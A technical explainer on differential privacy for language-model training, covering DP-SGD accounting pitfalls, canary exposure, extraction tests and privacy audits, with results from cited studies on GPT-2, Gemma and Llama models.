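Epsilon can be much larger with shuffling than with Poisson sampling. In a one-pass example with σ = 0.5, Chua and colleagues proved that epsilon is above 10.99 with shuffling, whereas the Poisson calculation gives less than 1.96. Reading the data in a fixed order gives 10.997, so shuffling hardly helped. With σ = 1.3, epsilon is above 0.26 with shuffling and below 0.031 with Poisson sampling.

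The proof uses an extreme dataset. Suppose batches hold 100 records, every ordinary record adds −1 to the sum, and the target record adds +1. Batches without the target sum to −100, and the batch with it sums to −98. If the target's place is empty, that batch sums to −99. Either way, one batch stands out, so an outsider can find and examine it. Under Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary, and an outsider learns nothing from the other records in a batch about whether the target is there.

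Real data rarely helps an attacker this much. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) attacked a small image classifier with a reported epsilon of 1.0. They measured leakage equivalent to an epsilon of 3.46 when batches held 100 records, but 0.96 when they held 1,000. Still, the guarantee is meant to hold for every dataset, so a developer who shuffles can't claim the epsilon calculated for Poisson sampling.

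The simplest remedy is to sample as the accountant assumes. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues proposed a practical version, truncated Poisson sampling, which pads and trims the batches to a fixed size, as VaultGemma's training program did. Trimming departs slightly from true Poisson sampling, which adds a term to delta:

Extra delta = T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[batch exceeds the maximum]

VaultGemma's batches had room for 6,299 more sequences than the expected batch size, and the batch size had a standard deviation of about 720. A batch would therefore have to exceed its expected size by nearly nine standard deviations to overflow, which has a probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ per step. Over 100,000 steps, this adds about 10⁻¹² to delta, a hundredth of the reported value.

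Replacing shuffling with Poisson sampling reduces accuracy only a little. Chua and colleagues trained models to predict clicks on 46 million online advertisements, and the two methods gave similar accuracy at the same noise level. Shuffling needs more noise to reach the same epsilon. With that extra noise, it was less accurate than Poisson sampling at small epsilons and slightly more accurate at large ones. Without any noise, Poisson sampling was less accurate, probably because it misses about 37% of the records in a run the length of one pass over the data.

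### Tuning runs

Developers rarely find a good learning rate and clipping norm on the first attempt. If they train twenty models on the private data and release the best one, their choice depends on all twenty runs. A privacy calculation based only on the released model's settings leaves out the privacy loss from the other nineteen.

Under composition, twenty training runs multiply μ by √20, so in the example with σ = 1, μ rises from 0.41 to 1.85 and the approximate epsilon rises from 1.6 to about 9. This calculation assumes all twenty models are released, so it overstates the privacy loss from releasing only the best one.

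Tuning without noise takes less compute but gives no privacy guarantee. Ertan and van Dijk chose their optimiser settings this way, which was harmless because they used public benchmarks. With private data, nothing would limit one record's influence on the choice. A learning rate picked from seven candidates carries less than three bits of information, so the practical risk is probably small, but the published epsilon doesn't account for it. Tuning on public data, as Xu and colleagues recommend for keyboard models, avoids the problem.

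### Hidden intermediate models

Shuffling and uncounted tuning make the reported epsilon too small. It can also be much too large when an outsider can only download the finished model, because standard accounting calculates it as if the outsider saw the noisy gradient of every step, and therefore every intermediate model.

Steinke and colleagues estimated the difference by supposing that the loss is a linear function of the weights. Each record's gradient is then the same at every step, and the final weights depend only on the sum of all the gradients and all the noise. In the worst case, the outsider has to tell these two distributions apart:

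With the record: Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T)

Without the record: N(0, σ²T)

In the running example, the record contributes about 10 units to the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of 31.6 units for σ = 1 and 15.8 units for σ = 0.5. Epsilon is about 1.3 for σ = 1 and about 3 for σ = 0.5, compared with about 1.6 and 12 under standard accounting. Hiding the intermediate models matters most when the noise is low, because a single step can then reveal the record to someone who sees that step.

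The researchers also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 model on a collection of dialogues. With batches of 2,048, 1,024 and 512 records, standard accounting gave epsilons of 8, 14 and 26, but the linear estimate stayed at about 6. By attacking the finished models, they demonstrated leakage of only about 2 in all three cases.

The linear estimate is not a guarantee, because neural networks are not linear. Steinke and colleagues constructed cases where it is too low, including a dataset designed so that the final weights encode the whole history of training. Other researchers have proved better bounds for the final model when the loss is convex, but a neural network's loss is not convex. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that no general improvement is possible under Poisson sampling without further assumptions about the loss. A developer can therefore use the linear estimate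 to compare settings, but has to publish the standard epsilon. The estimate also no longer applies if intermediate checkpoints become public.

### A divisor that depends on the data

After adding the noise, DP-SGD divides the sum by the expected batch size. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the usual proof leaves out this division. If the program calculates the divisor as N · q, where N is the actual number of records, removing one record changes the divisor slightly, which rescales the entire update, including the noise.

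The change is about one part in N, too small to detect in any single weight. But a model with d weights provides d samples of the noise, enough to estimate its size to about one part in √(2d). The rescaling therefore shifts that estimate by roughly √(2d)/N standard deviations per step. For a billion weights and VaultGemma's billions of sequences, this is negligible. For a billion weights and 50,000 records, as when fine-tuning a large model, it is about 0.9 at every step, and an outsider who saw many steps could easily detect it.

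Wang and colleagues proved that the guarantee gets weaker as the number of weights grows. Their analysis is exact only when q = 1, meaning that every record takes part in every step. At lower sampling rates they calculated weaker guarantees than the usual ones, but this does not show whether the actual leakage is larger. They also attacked single training steps of four published methods and measured more leakage than the usual analysis allows. Those tests compared datasets of only four and five records, because larger ones required too much computation.

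Opacus, Meta's library for DP training, rounds the divisor down to a whole number in its recent versions. Removing a record then usually changes nothing, but sometimes it changes the divisor by a full unit. With q = 0.005, for example, going from 60,000 records to 59,999 lowers the divisor from 300 to 299. For a model with 1.5 million weights, a change of one part in 300 is several times larger than the error in estimating the noise, so a single step could reveal the removal. An earlier audit of Opacus by Cebere and colleagues had found accurate accounting on large datasets but excess leakage on small ones, about 2.5 against a stated epsilon of 1.2. Wang and colleagues dispute that the problem is limited to small datasets.

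The paper's own appendix gives the main reason not to worry about DP-SGD in general. If the divisor is the same with and without the record, dividing by it reveals nothing new, and the usual guarantee holds. A developer can ensure this by fixing q and the divisor in advance at values that don't depend on the exact number of records.

### A floor under the noise multiplier

Ertan and van Dijk asked how small the noise multiplier can be before privacy fails, whatever accountant the developer uses. They considered training that makes one pass through shuffled data in M steps. They assumed that an outsider sees every update and knows the gradients of all the other records, and that the target record's gradient has the maximum norm clipping allows.

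After subtracting everything known, the outsider has M noisy readings. In units of the noise, one of them has a shift of 1/σ if the record was present. The largest of M purely random readings is typically somewhat below √(2 ln M). If 1/σ is greater than √(2 ln M), the shifted reading tends to stand out, and looking at the largest reading is a good test for the record. This gives a minimum:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

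The minimum noise level is 0.27 for 1,000 steps and still 0.17 for 23 million steps. Below the minimum for 1,000 steps, the outsider's false-alarm and missed-detection rates add up to at most about 55%, compared with 100% for random guessing. Poisson sampling has the same minimum, but the outsider's advantage below that level is only about 63% as large, because the record may never be picked.

For typical numbers of steps and a very small delta, the theorem implies that a noise multiplier below the minimum gives an epsilon of at least about 1, which is a fairly mild bound. The paper reports much larger values from running the shuffling accountant of Chua and colleagues at exactly the minimum. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small images, with batches of 128, epsilon was at least 19.5 after one pass through the data and 219 after 25. Staying above the minimum is therefore necessary for strong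 privacy but far from sufficient.

Ertan and van Dijk also measured how much this amount of noise reduces accuracy. The accuracy of a transformer with 136 million weights that sorts news articles by topic fell from 91.4% to 82.6% after 25 passes with batches of 128. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 40.4% after ten passes with the same batch size, but only from 70.5% to 59.8% with batches of 512. This smaller drop with larger batches is consistent with the ratio σ/B. The drops are probably overestimates, because the experiments kept the optimiser settings from training without noise.

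The theorem doesn't rule out useful private models. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 is about three times the minimum for 100,000 steps, and its very large batches kept the noise in the average gradient small. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumption of an outsider who sees everything, not to DP-SGD itself. They suggest weaker but still meaningful definitions of privacy as one way around it.

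## Testing a trained model for memorisation

A privacy accountant can't detect a bug in the code or measure how much the finished model has memorised. To check for both, developers can plant random sequences in the training data, prompt the model with real training text, or try to guess which records the model trained on.

### Canaries and exposure

Carlini and colleagues set out the canary test in *The Secret Sharer*:

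1. Choose a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Fill the blanks at random, so that nothing else in the training data helps to predict them.
3. Insert the result, the canary, into the training data a chosen number of times.
4. Train the model with exactly the settings planned for the final version.
5. Compute the model's loss on the canary and on the other possible fillings, and rank them from the lowest loss to the highest.

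Exposure converts the canary's rank into bits:

Exposure = log₂(number of possible fillings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

Nine digits allow 10⁹ fillings, and log₂(10⁹) is 29.9:

Rank 1: 29.9 − 0 = 29.9

Rank 1,000: 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9

Rank 500 million: 29.9 − 28.9 = 1.0

The maximum is therefore about 30 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses someone would need if they tried the fillings in the model's order.

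In one experiment, the model ranked the canary 281265017 as the most likely of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. It gave the canary about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed by one digit. However, the most likely first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who typed those words and accepted the most likely digit each time would not have seen the canary. Exposure measures what a determined searcher could find, which can be much more than the model produces in ordinary use.

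A canary that the model has not learned has a random rank, so its exposure has a median of 1 bit and a mean of about 1.44 bits. The mean is higher because a few canaries rank near the top by chance. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, recommends comparing results with these baselines and prefers the median, which outliers affect less. The chance that an unlearned canary reaches an exposure of x bits is 2⁻ˣ. About one in 1,000 unlearned canaries will reach 10 bits by chance, so one high score among many canaries is weak evidence of memorisation.

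Ranking all billion fillings takes a billion loss calculations, so testers usually draw a random sample. If 250 out of a million sampled fillings have a loss at least as low as the canary's, the exposure is about log₂(4,000), or 12 bits. If none do, the sample shows only that the exposure is probably around 20 bits or more. Carlini and colleagues estimated higher values by fitting a skewed normal distribution to the sampled losses. The fitted estimate can exceed the true maximum of 30 bits, which helps to distinguish a canary whose loss is slightly lower than every other filling's from one whose loss is far lower.

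The wording of the format made little difference in the experiments, but the number of possible fillings matters a lot. Eight random words from a vocabulary of 267,735 have a maximum exposure of 144 bits. An exposure of 30 would mean that a nine-digit number was completely memorised, but the eight words would still be practically impossible to find.

Exposure also depends on how many times a canary is inserted. Carlini and colleagues inserted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times into the billions of word sequences used to train Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 insertions raised it only to about 10 bits. By contrast, a small translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs memorised its canary completely after four insertions. Because models differ this much, developers need a curve of exposure against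 insertions for their own model and data. Comparing these curves at several noise multipliers shows how much the noise reduces memorisation.

### Extraction tests

Canaries are artificial, so a developer may also want to know whether a model repeats real text. In an extraction test, the tester gives the model the start of a training sequence and checks whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counts a sequence as extractable if the model produces the rest word for word when choosing the most likely token at every step. A more thorough search for likely continuations raised the share of extracted sequences by less than 2 percentage points on average.

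Google's recent model reports describe tests that prompt a model with 50 tokens from a training document and compare its output with the next 50 tokens. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a test on more than 700,000 documents, and the VaultGemma team used about a million samples. An output counts as exactly memorised if all 50 tokens match the original, and as approximately memorised if the edit distance is at most 10%, or about five inserted, deleted or changed tokens.

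A test that counts only exact matches would miss a model that repeats someone's letter with one word changed. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) makes this argument using a filter that blocks word-for-word copying of common training passages. A model with such a filter can pass an exact-match test and still produce close copies. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found approximate memorisation roughly 24 times as common as exact memorisation.

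The choice of test sequences can change the result more than the choice of model. Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on its training data, the Pile. It completed the last 50 tokens of 7% of 1,000-token sequences drawn uniformly at random. They also built a sample with equal numbers of sequences at each level of repetition, up to several hundred copies. On that sample, the model completed 65% of sequences after a prompt of 450 tokens and 33% after a prompt of 50.

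Both samples are valid, but the uniform one estimates how much of the whole collection the model can repeat, while the other shows how memorisation grows with repetition and prompt length. Sequences that occur in only one privacy unit are the most relevant for judging a noise level, because the guarantee weakens with each additional unit that contains them. The tester should also include the kind of text that needs protection, such as card numbers, since a random sample of web pages may contain hardly any.

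Even a large uniform sample can miss rare leaks. If none of a million randomly chosen sequences is extractable, the true rate is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence, so up to about 30,000 sequences in a collection of ten billion could still be extractable. Some text may also be extractable only with a longer prompt than the test provides.

### Completing text without having memorised it

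A correct continuation doesn't prove that the model memorised the tested sequence, because a model can continue a list of numbers or a common phrase that didn't appear in exactly that form in its training data. To measure this, Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave prompts from the Pile to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the repetition-balanced sample correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile. Its correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. Without this comparison, a tester would have counted the 6% as memorisation.

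In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found about 152,000 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half the model could produce when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

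The researchers searched the original training data for text similar to a few randomly chosen remaining sequences, and for each one found near-duplicates that the exact deletion had missed. When they instead deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the share of sequences the model could still complete fell to about 1%. Most of these were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment on another model and found that many of the texts it could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

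Near-duplicates also complicate tests of differential privacy. If a hundred web pages quote the same paragraph with small changes, deleting one page hardly affects the model's ability to complete the paragraph. The privacy guarantee for that page may therefore hold even if an extraction test finds a match. Before concluding that too little noise was added, the tester should search the training data for other versions of the text, or run the same prompts on a model trained without that page.

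Random canaries largely avoid the problem if the tester keeps some of them out of training as a control group. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) count how many canaries from the training data a model completes and subtract the number of control canaries it completes. On average, this cancels out successes that come from general knowledge of language.

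### From guesses to a lower bound on epsilon

A privacy audit measures leakage on the same scale as the privacy guarantee. Suppose a tester trains 500 models with a canary and 500 without it, then uses each model's loss on the canary to guess whether the model was trained on it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of "yes" guesses among models trained with the canary, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of "yes" guesses among models trained without it.

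In the definition of differential privacy, let S be the set of models that lead to a "yes". The definition then says that TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which gives:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the tester correctly says "yes" for 300 of the 500 models with the canary and wrongly says "yes" for 25 of the 500 without it. The true positive rate (TPR) is then 60% and the false positive rate (FPR) is 5%. Ignoring delta, the lower bound on epsilon is ln(60/5) = ln(12), or about 2.5. Some of the difference between the rates may be due to chance, so the tester replaces them with cautious limits. With 97.5% confidence for each limit, the TPR is at least 55.6% and the FPR is at most 7.3%, which lowers the bound to about 2.0. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also uses a matching formula for "no" answers and reports the larger of the two bounds.

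Exposure scores can be converted in the same way. Jagielski supposes that the tester guesses "yes" whenever a sequence has a lower loss than the median canary. By definition this identifies half of the canaries, and the share of untrained sequences below the same threshold follows from the median exposure:

ε ≥ ln(2) · (median exposure − 1)

A median exposure of 5 bits gives an estimated lower bound on ε of about 2.8. This figure needs a correction for sampling error, and the simple formula is based on the assumption that the losses of different canaries are independent.

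Training a thousand language models for one audit is usually too expensive. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes a method that uses many canaries in a single model instead. The tester flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains the model once and ranks the canaries by score. The tester then guesses "included" for those at the top and "excluded" for those at the bottom, and makes no guess about the uncertain ones in between.

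If delta is zero, the guarantee limits the odds of correctly guessing whether a record was in the training data to e^ε to 1. For an epsilon of 1, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right. This limit is lower than the 82% limit for guessing a yes-or-no fact inside a record, because the definition directly compares a record's presence with its absence. A tester who makes 100 guesses needs about 84 correct ones to show with 99% confidence that epsilon is at least 1.

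The number of guesses also limits how large an epsilon the audit can confirm. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 show only that epsilon is at least about 3, so this audit could never confirm an epsilon of 4. The tester should fix the number of guesses in advance. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tried every combination of "included" and "excluded" guesses and reported the largest bound. Choosing the best of many results overstates the confidence unless the tester corrects for it.

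One-run audits also tend to miss some leakage. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) notes that the original method gives too low a bound even for simple Gaussian noise with carefully chosen settings. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) found bounds close to zero for every type of canary in image classifiers trained at an epsilon of 1. More recent methods make better use of canaries' scores. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), for example, proves that a canary's score approaches a normal distribution over many training steps, and uses this to audit a single run.

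### Auditing large language models

Until 2025, one-run audits of language models trained with realistic privacy guarantees found almost nothing when the tester could see only the finished model's output probabilities. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributed this to weak canaries. Developers had mostly used random tokens, which can be hard for a model to learn.

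Their canaries consist of a start of ordinary length followed by a secret, usually a single token. They compared five choices of secret: a random token, one of the rarest tokens in the training data, part of a pair of tokens that rarely occur together, the token that the model considered least likely, and a new token added to the vocabulary and used nowhere else. Each token has its own row of weights in the model, and the row for a new token changes noticeably only if the training data contains that canary.

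They first fine-tuned ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families without DP. For the audits they trained with DP-SGD at a stated epsilon of 4, using 1,000 canaries, of which about half went into the training data, and 100 guesses. The table gives results for one of the models without DP, and the average bound from four audits of the smallest GPT-2 model:

| Secret | Trained canaries found at 1% false alarms, Qwen2.5-0.5B without DP | Lower bound on epsilon, GPT-2 at a stated epsilon of 4 (95% confidence) |
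|---|---|---|
| Random token | 4.2% | 0.09 |
| Least likely token according to the model | 7.2% | 0.23 |
| Rare token | 15.0% | 0.49 |
| Rare pair | 19.2% | 0.54 |
| New token | 49.6% | 0.97 |

The training method and the stated guarantee are the same in every row of the last column. A tester who used random tokens would have concluded that the model leaked almost nothing. With new tokens, the bound ranged from 0.40 to 1.29 across six models and was lowest for a Pythia model that had trained poorly.

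The audit worked only under favourable conditions. Each canary appeared in about 100 training steps on average. When Panda and colleagues cut training to ten steps, so that each canary appeared about once, the bound fell to zero. It also fell to zero when the loss covered every token of the canary, as in ordinary pre-training, instead of only the secret. The new tokens also raised perplexity slightly, from 22.5 to 23.3 in one DP run.

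The true epsilon may be above 1 even when the bound is near 1. The gap between 1 and 4 may come partly from standard accounting, which assumes that an outsider sees every intermediate model, and partly from a test that is still too weak. With 100 guesses, the test could not have given a bound above 2.99.

Mitchell and colleagues showed that tests with weak canaries can easily miss that the noise level is too low. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the Enron emails with a noise multiplier of 1/256, far too small for a meaningful privacy guarantee. They tried canaries made of random tokens, real emails, invented personal details and repeated rare pairs. None crossed their threshold for concern, which was detecting 75% of trained canaries at a 25% false-alarm rate.

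Only canaries written by a language model crossed the threshold. The researchers prompted that model for realistic office emails at a raised sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The text was odd enough to stand out but close enough to normal language for the model being tested to learn. The best temperature depended on how many weights were trainable, so a canary that works well for one training method may fail for another.

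### Reading the results

| Test | What a high score shows | What a low score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The model favours a random sequence that it could have learned only from the training data | Real text that is easier to memorise than the canary |
| Extraction | The model can reproduce the text, though perhaps from other copies or general patterns | Untested sequences, and text that needs a longer prompt |
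| Privacy audit | Training leaked at least this much about the canaries, at the stated confidence | Leakage that better canaries or more guesses would reveal |

None of these tests can guarantee privacy. Rare canaries had negligible exposure in Smart Compose, but that result does not limit what the model could reveal about other text. Mitchell and colleagues say that low measured leakage is necessary but often insufficient, and they also recommend formal methods such as DP-SGD.

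Audits are useful for finding bugs because they can disprove a privacy guarantee. If an audit's lower bound on epsilon exceeds the stated value, the code or the accounting probably contains an error. At 95% confidence, a correct program can still fail up to one audit in 20, so the tester should repeat a failed audit before looking for a bug.

The audit must also use the same privacy unit as the guarantee. Suppose a developer states an epsilon of 2 per sequence, and the tester puts each canary into ten separate sequences. If the audit gives a lower bound of 8, the guarantee may still be correct because, ignoring delta, it allows an epsilon of up to 10 × 2 = 20 for a group of ten sequences. Jagielski corrects for this by dividing the bound by the number of copies, which gives 0.8 per sequence. With a single copy of each canary, a bound of 8 would have disproved the guarantee.

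If the stated epsilon of 2 applies to users, the ten copies can all belong to one invented user, and a lower bound of 8 disproves the claim without being divided by ten. An audit with one sequence per user can also disprove a user-level guarantee, but it is a weaker test. For example, if the program clips each sentence's gradient instead of each user's combined gradient, a user with one sentence looks properly protected. Only a canary spread over many of a user's sentences is likely to reveal the error.

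## How the noise level changes memorisation

Carlini and colleagues used their canary test to find out how much noise it takes to stop memorisation. They planted one canary with nine random digits in the Penn Treebank, the 5-megabyte collection of financial news from their other experiments. They then trained seven small character-level models with DP-SGD for 100 epochs each, with a clipping norm of 10, a delta of 10⁻⁹ and different amounts of noise. Each model had about 600,000 weights. Six of them used RMSProp, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight, and one used plain gradient descent. Two models without DP served as baselines:

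| Training | Epsilon | Test loss | Exposure (bits) | Canary extractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp with DP | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 | No |
| RMSProp with DP | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 | No |
| RMSProp with DP | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 | No |
| RMSProp with DP | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 | No |
| RMSProp with DP | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.32 | 3.2 | No |
| RMSProp with DP | 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 | No |
| Plain gradient descent with DP | No finite bound | 2.11 | 3.6 | No |
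| Plain gradient descent without DP | None | 1.86 | 9.5 | No |
| RMSProp without DP | None | 1.17 | 31.0 | Yes |

Without noise, the RMSProp model memorised the digits completely. Its exposure is slightly above the 30-bit maximum because the researchers estimated it from a fitted curve. With DP, exposure stayed close to the level of an unlearned canary, however little noise they added. But test loss rose from 8% above the non-private baseline at an epsilon of 10⁹ to 44% above it at 0.65. The additional noise gave a meaningful privacy guarantee but did not clearly reduce exposure further.

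Noise did not prevent memorisation simply by making the models worse. The model trained with plain gradient descent and no DP had a higher test loss than all six RMSProp models trained with DP, yet it memorised the canary more than they did, with an exposure of 9.5 bits.

Weight decay, dropout at rates as high as 90% and storing the weights in 8 bits did not prevent memorisation, although weight decay improved the loss on unseen text. None of these methods limits how far a single record can move the weights.

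### Why very little noise was enough

For a nine-digit number, any epsilon above ln(10⁹), or about 20.7, does not rule out a correct guess with certainty, so neither an epsilon of 89 nor one of 10⁹ guarantees this canary any protection. At very low noise levels, the moments accountant gives an epsilon of roughly T/σ², where T is the number of training steps and σ is the noise multiplier. In a run of 10,000 steps, an epsilon of 10⁹ therefore corresponds to a noise multiplier of only about 0.003.

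Part of the protection probably came from clipping. At every noise level, DP-SGD shortens the canary's gradient if it exceeds the clipping threshold. Carlini and colleagues did not train a model with clipping and no noise, so their results can't separate the effect of clipping from that of noise, but later work on speech recognisers found that clipping alone reduces memorisation.

The exposure test is also much weaker than the attack that the privacy guarantee assumes. That attacker sees every noisy gradient and knows the other records. With a noise multiplier of 0.003, the attacker would find a canary gradient at the clipping limit more than 300 times as large as the noise in its direction. The exposure test uses only the finished model's probabilities, after thousands of other updates have partly overwritten the canary's contributions.

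The calculated epsilon may be far too high. Carlini and colleagues cite measurements in which leakage was orders of magnitude below the theoretical limit, and the gap was widest at large epsilons.

Converting the guarantee to a single epsilon and delta loses information too, especially about long secrets. Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*, derived a limit directly from the Rényi guarantee. If p₀ is the chance of guessing a secret from a model trained without it, and p₁ the chance from a model trained with it, then

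p₁ ≤ (e^d · p₀)^((α − 1)/α)

Here α is any order above 1, and d is the Rényi bound for that order. Each α gives a valid limit, so we can use the smallest limit.

The earlier example with σ = 0.5, q = 0.01 and 1,000 steps behaves roughly like a single release of Gaussian noise with μ = 2.32. For such a release, d = αμ²/2. A random sixteen-digit card number has p₀ = 10⁻¹⁶, and the best order is about 3.7:

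d = 3.7 × 2.32² / 2 ≈ 10

p₁ ≤ (e^10 × 10⁻¹⁶)^(2.7/3.7) ≈ 3 in a billion

The same run has an epsilon of about 12 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Those two numbers alone give a limit of about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from delta. For a yes-or-no fact, the Rényi formula gives no useful limit at any order. Stock and colleagues conclude that some noise levels fail to hide whether a known record was in the training data but still make it hard for an attacker to recover a long, unknown secret.

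### What a single canary cannot show

Each model in the Penn Treebank experiment contained only one canary, so chance could easily explain the differences between the noisy models. An unlearned canary scores above 3.2 bits about 11% of the time. The rise from 1.1 bits at the smallest epsilon to 3.2 bits at 2 × 10⁸ is therefore weak evidence that less noise led to more memorisation.

The scores don't prove that memorisation was absent either. All seven noisy models scored above 1 bit, the median for unlearned canaries. Seven independent unlearned canaries would all score above the median in only 1 in 128 experiments on average. The models may have memorised the number slightly. Alternatively, if every run used the same digits, that number may have been slightly easier to predict than most, even for a model never trained on it.

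Memorisation is easier to measure with many canaries. *Wide Network Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) describes a test that examines how the ranks of three-word canaries are distributed. If a model has memorised nothing, high and low ranks should be equally common. The distribution was close to uniform with a noise multiplier of 0.5, but without DP the ranks clustered at the end that indicates memorisation.

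However, canaries can interfere with one another. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports tests on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model fine-tuned to rewrite synthetic emails. Canaries with two copies had exposure well above the baseline when the training data mixed canaries with between 2 and 64 copies each, but their exposure fell to the baseline when every canary had two copies. Exposure was also higher for canaries that came later in training. A developer who plants rare and frequent canaries together may therefore overestimate how strongly the model memorises rare text, while one who plants a single canary near the start of training may underestimate memorisation.

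Mitchell and colleagues compared canaries and found that memorisation also depends on the type of text, so a model with low exposure for one nine-digit number may still have memorised names, addresses or whole sentences.

### Later tests on GPT-2

Later experiments mostly used fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, memorises planted text quickly during fine-tuning. In one test, the canaries ended in about five random words from a list of ten, for a maximum exposure of around 17 bits. With ten copies in the fine-tuning data, exposure averaged 17.2 bits without noise. At an epsilon of 3, it averaged 1.3 bits, which is about the average for canaries the model has not learned. The privacy guarantee alone would not have ensured such low exposure, because an epsilon of 3 for one record becomes 30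 for ten records.

Stock and colleagues planted a card number in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after the words "John Doe's credit card number is". They fine-tuned GPT-2 for 186,000 steps with a clipping norm of 1 and noise multipliers between 0.3 and 0.5. An ordinary record was used in about 52 of these steps. Leakage was negligible at that frequency, so they made the card number appear up to 280 times as often as other records.

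Without noise or clipping, the model eventually gave the correct sixteen digits a probability of 67%. With DP, this probability rose gradually as the noise multiplier fell, unlike in the Penn Treebank results, but the researchers could not fully reconstruct the number even at a multiplier of 0.3. They calculated the probability of all sixteen digits directly, which let them track small changes long before the model was likely to produce the number.

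Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models*, tested whole sentences instead of numbers. They were concerned that someone could plant embarrassing text in the data behind a predictive keyboard. They wrote 50 sensitive sentences and planted them in posts from the forum site Reddit, then fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2 with 82 million weights, for one epoch. Afterwards they gave the model each sentence without its last two words. They counted how often the model's most likely continuation was correct, and how often the correct words were among its four best candidates:

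| Training examples per sentence | Epsilon | Correct first choice (of 50) | Correct in top four (of 50) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No DP | 0 | 3 | 3.50 |
| 64 | No DP | 6 | 8 | 3.50 |
| 128 | No DP | 25 | 36 | 3.50 |
| 256 | No DP | 50 | 50 | 3.50 |
| 256 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3.78 |

Each example in the DP run contained the sentence four times, so the model trained on 1,024 copies of each sentence and still completed none of them. The increase in test loss corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 33 to 44.

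The formal guarantee is again much weaker than the protection seen in the test. An epsilon of 8 for one example becomes 2,048 for 256 examples, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. The completion test is also fairly insensitive. With 32 examples and no DP, the model's first choice was never correct, although three endings were already among its top four candidates. A noisy model could also have learned something about the sentences without being able to complete them.

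Removing personal details automatically protected only two of the 50 sentences, because only two ended in something that the software recognised as sensitive. Weight decay helped in one case, an older type of network that Downey and colleagues also trained from scratch. With 128 examples per sentence, this network completed 46 of the 50. Weight decay at 20 times the most accurate setting cut this to 10 and raised the test loss from 3.90 to 4.14. With 256 examples, however, the same model completed 47. Weight decay did not reduce memorisation in DistilGPT2. The researchers suggest that this is because it pulls weights towards zero, and an already trained model's weights need not be near zero.

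### Different memorisation at the same epsilon

These experiments compare models with and without noise, so they don't show whether two models with the same epsilon memorise equally. Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, noted that the practical effect of DP on large language models was still unclear, especially across fine-tuning methods.

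Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, found that models with the same privacy guarantee can memorise very different amounts. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on 33,000 Enron emails, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on TOFU, a set of profiles of invented authors. For each epsilon they tried many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, including 60 combinations in each Llama 2 setting. They calculated the noise multiplier for each combination so that epsilon stayed the same. To exclude models that had barely learned anything, they kept only those with at least 90% of the best model's improvement on unseen text.

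The researchers asked each model questions about the invented authors, such as what genre one of them writes in, and counted how often the answer contained the correct genre. For the emails, they looked for the shortest prompt that made the model produce a secret such as a phone number. They divided the length of the secret by the length of that prompt, so a higher ratio means stronger memorisation.

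At an epsilon of 8, some versions of the smaller Llama 2 model gave the correct genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others did so for very few. All versions had the same starting point and training data, an enlarged set of author profiles with several paraphrases of each fact. Changing the random seed made much less difference than changing the settings. The spread was wider for larger models, larger datasets and larger epsilons. Average memorisation also rose with epsilon, so the noise level still mattered.

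The researchers then estimated the effect of each setting at a fixed epsilon, using GPT-2 at an epsilon of 4 and Llama 2 at 16. The table converts their coefficients into the effect of doubling one setting, assuming natural logarithms:

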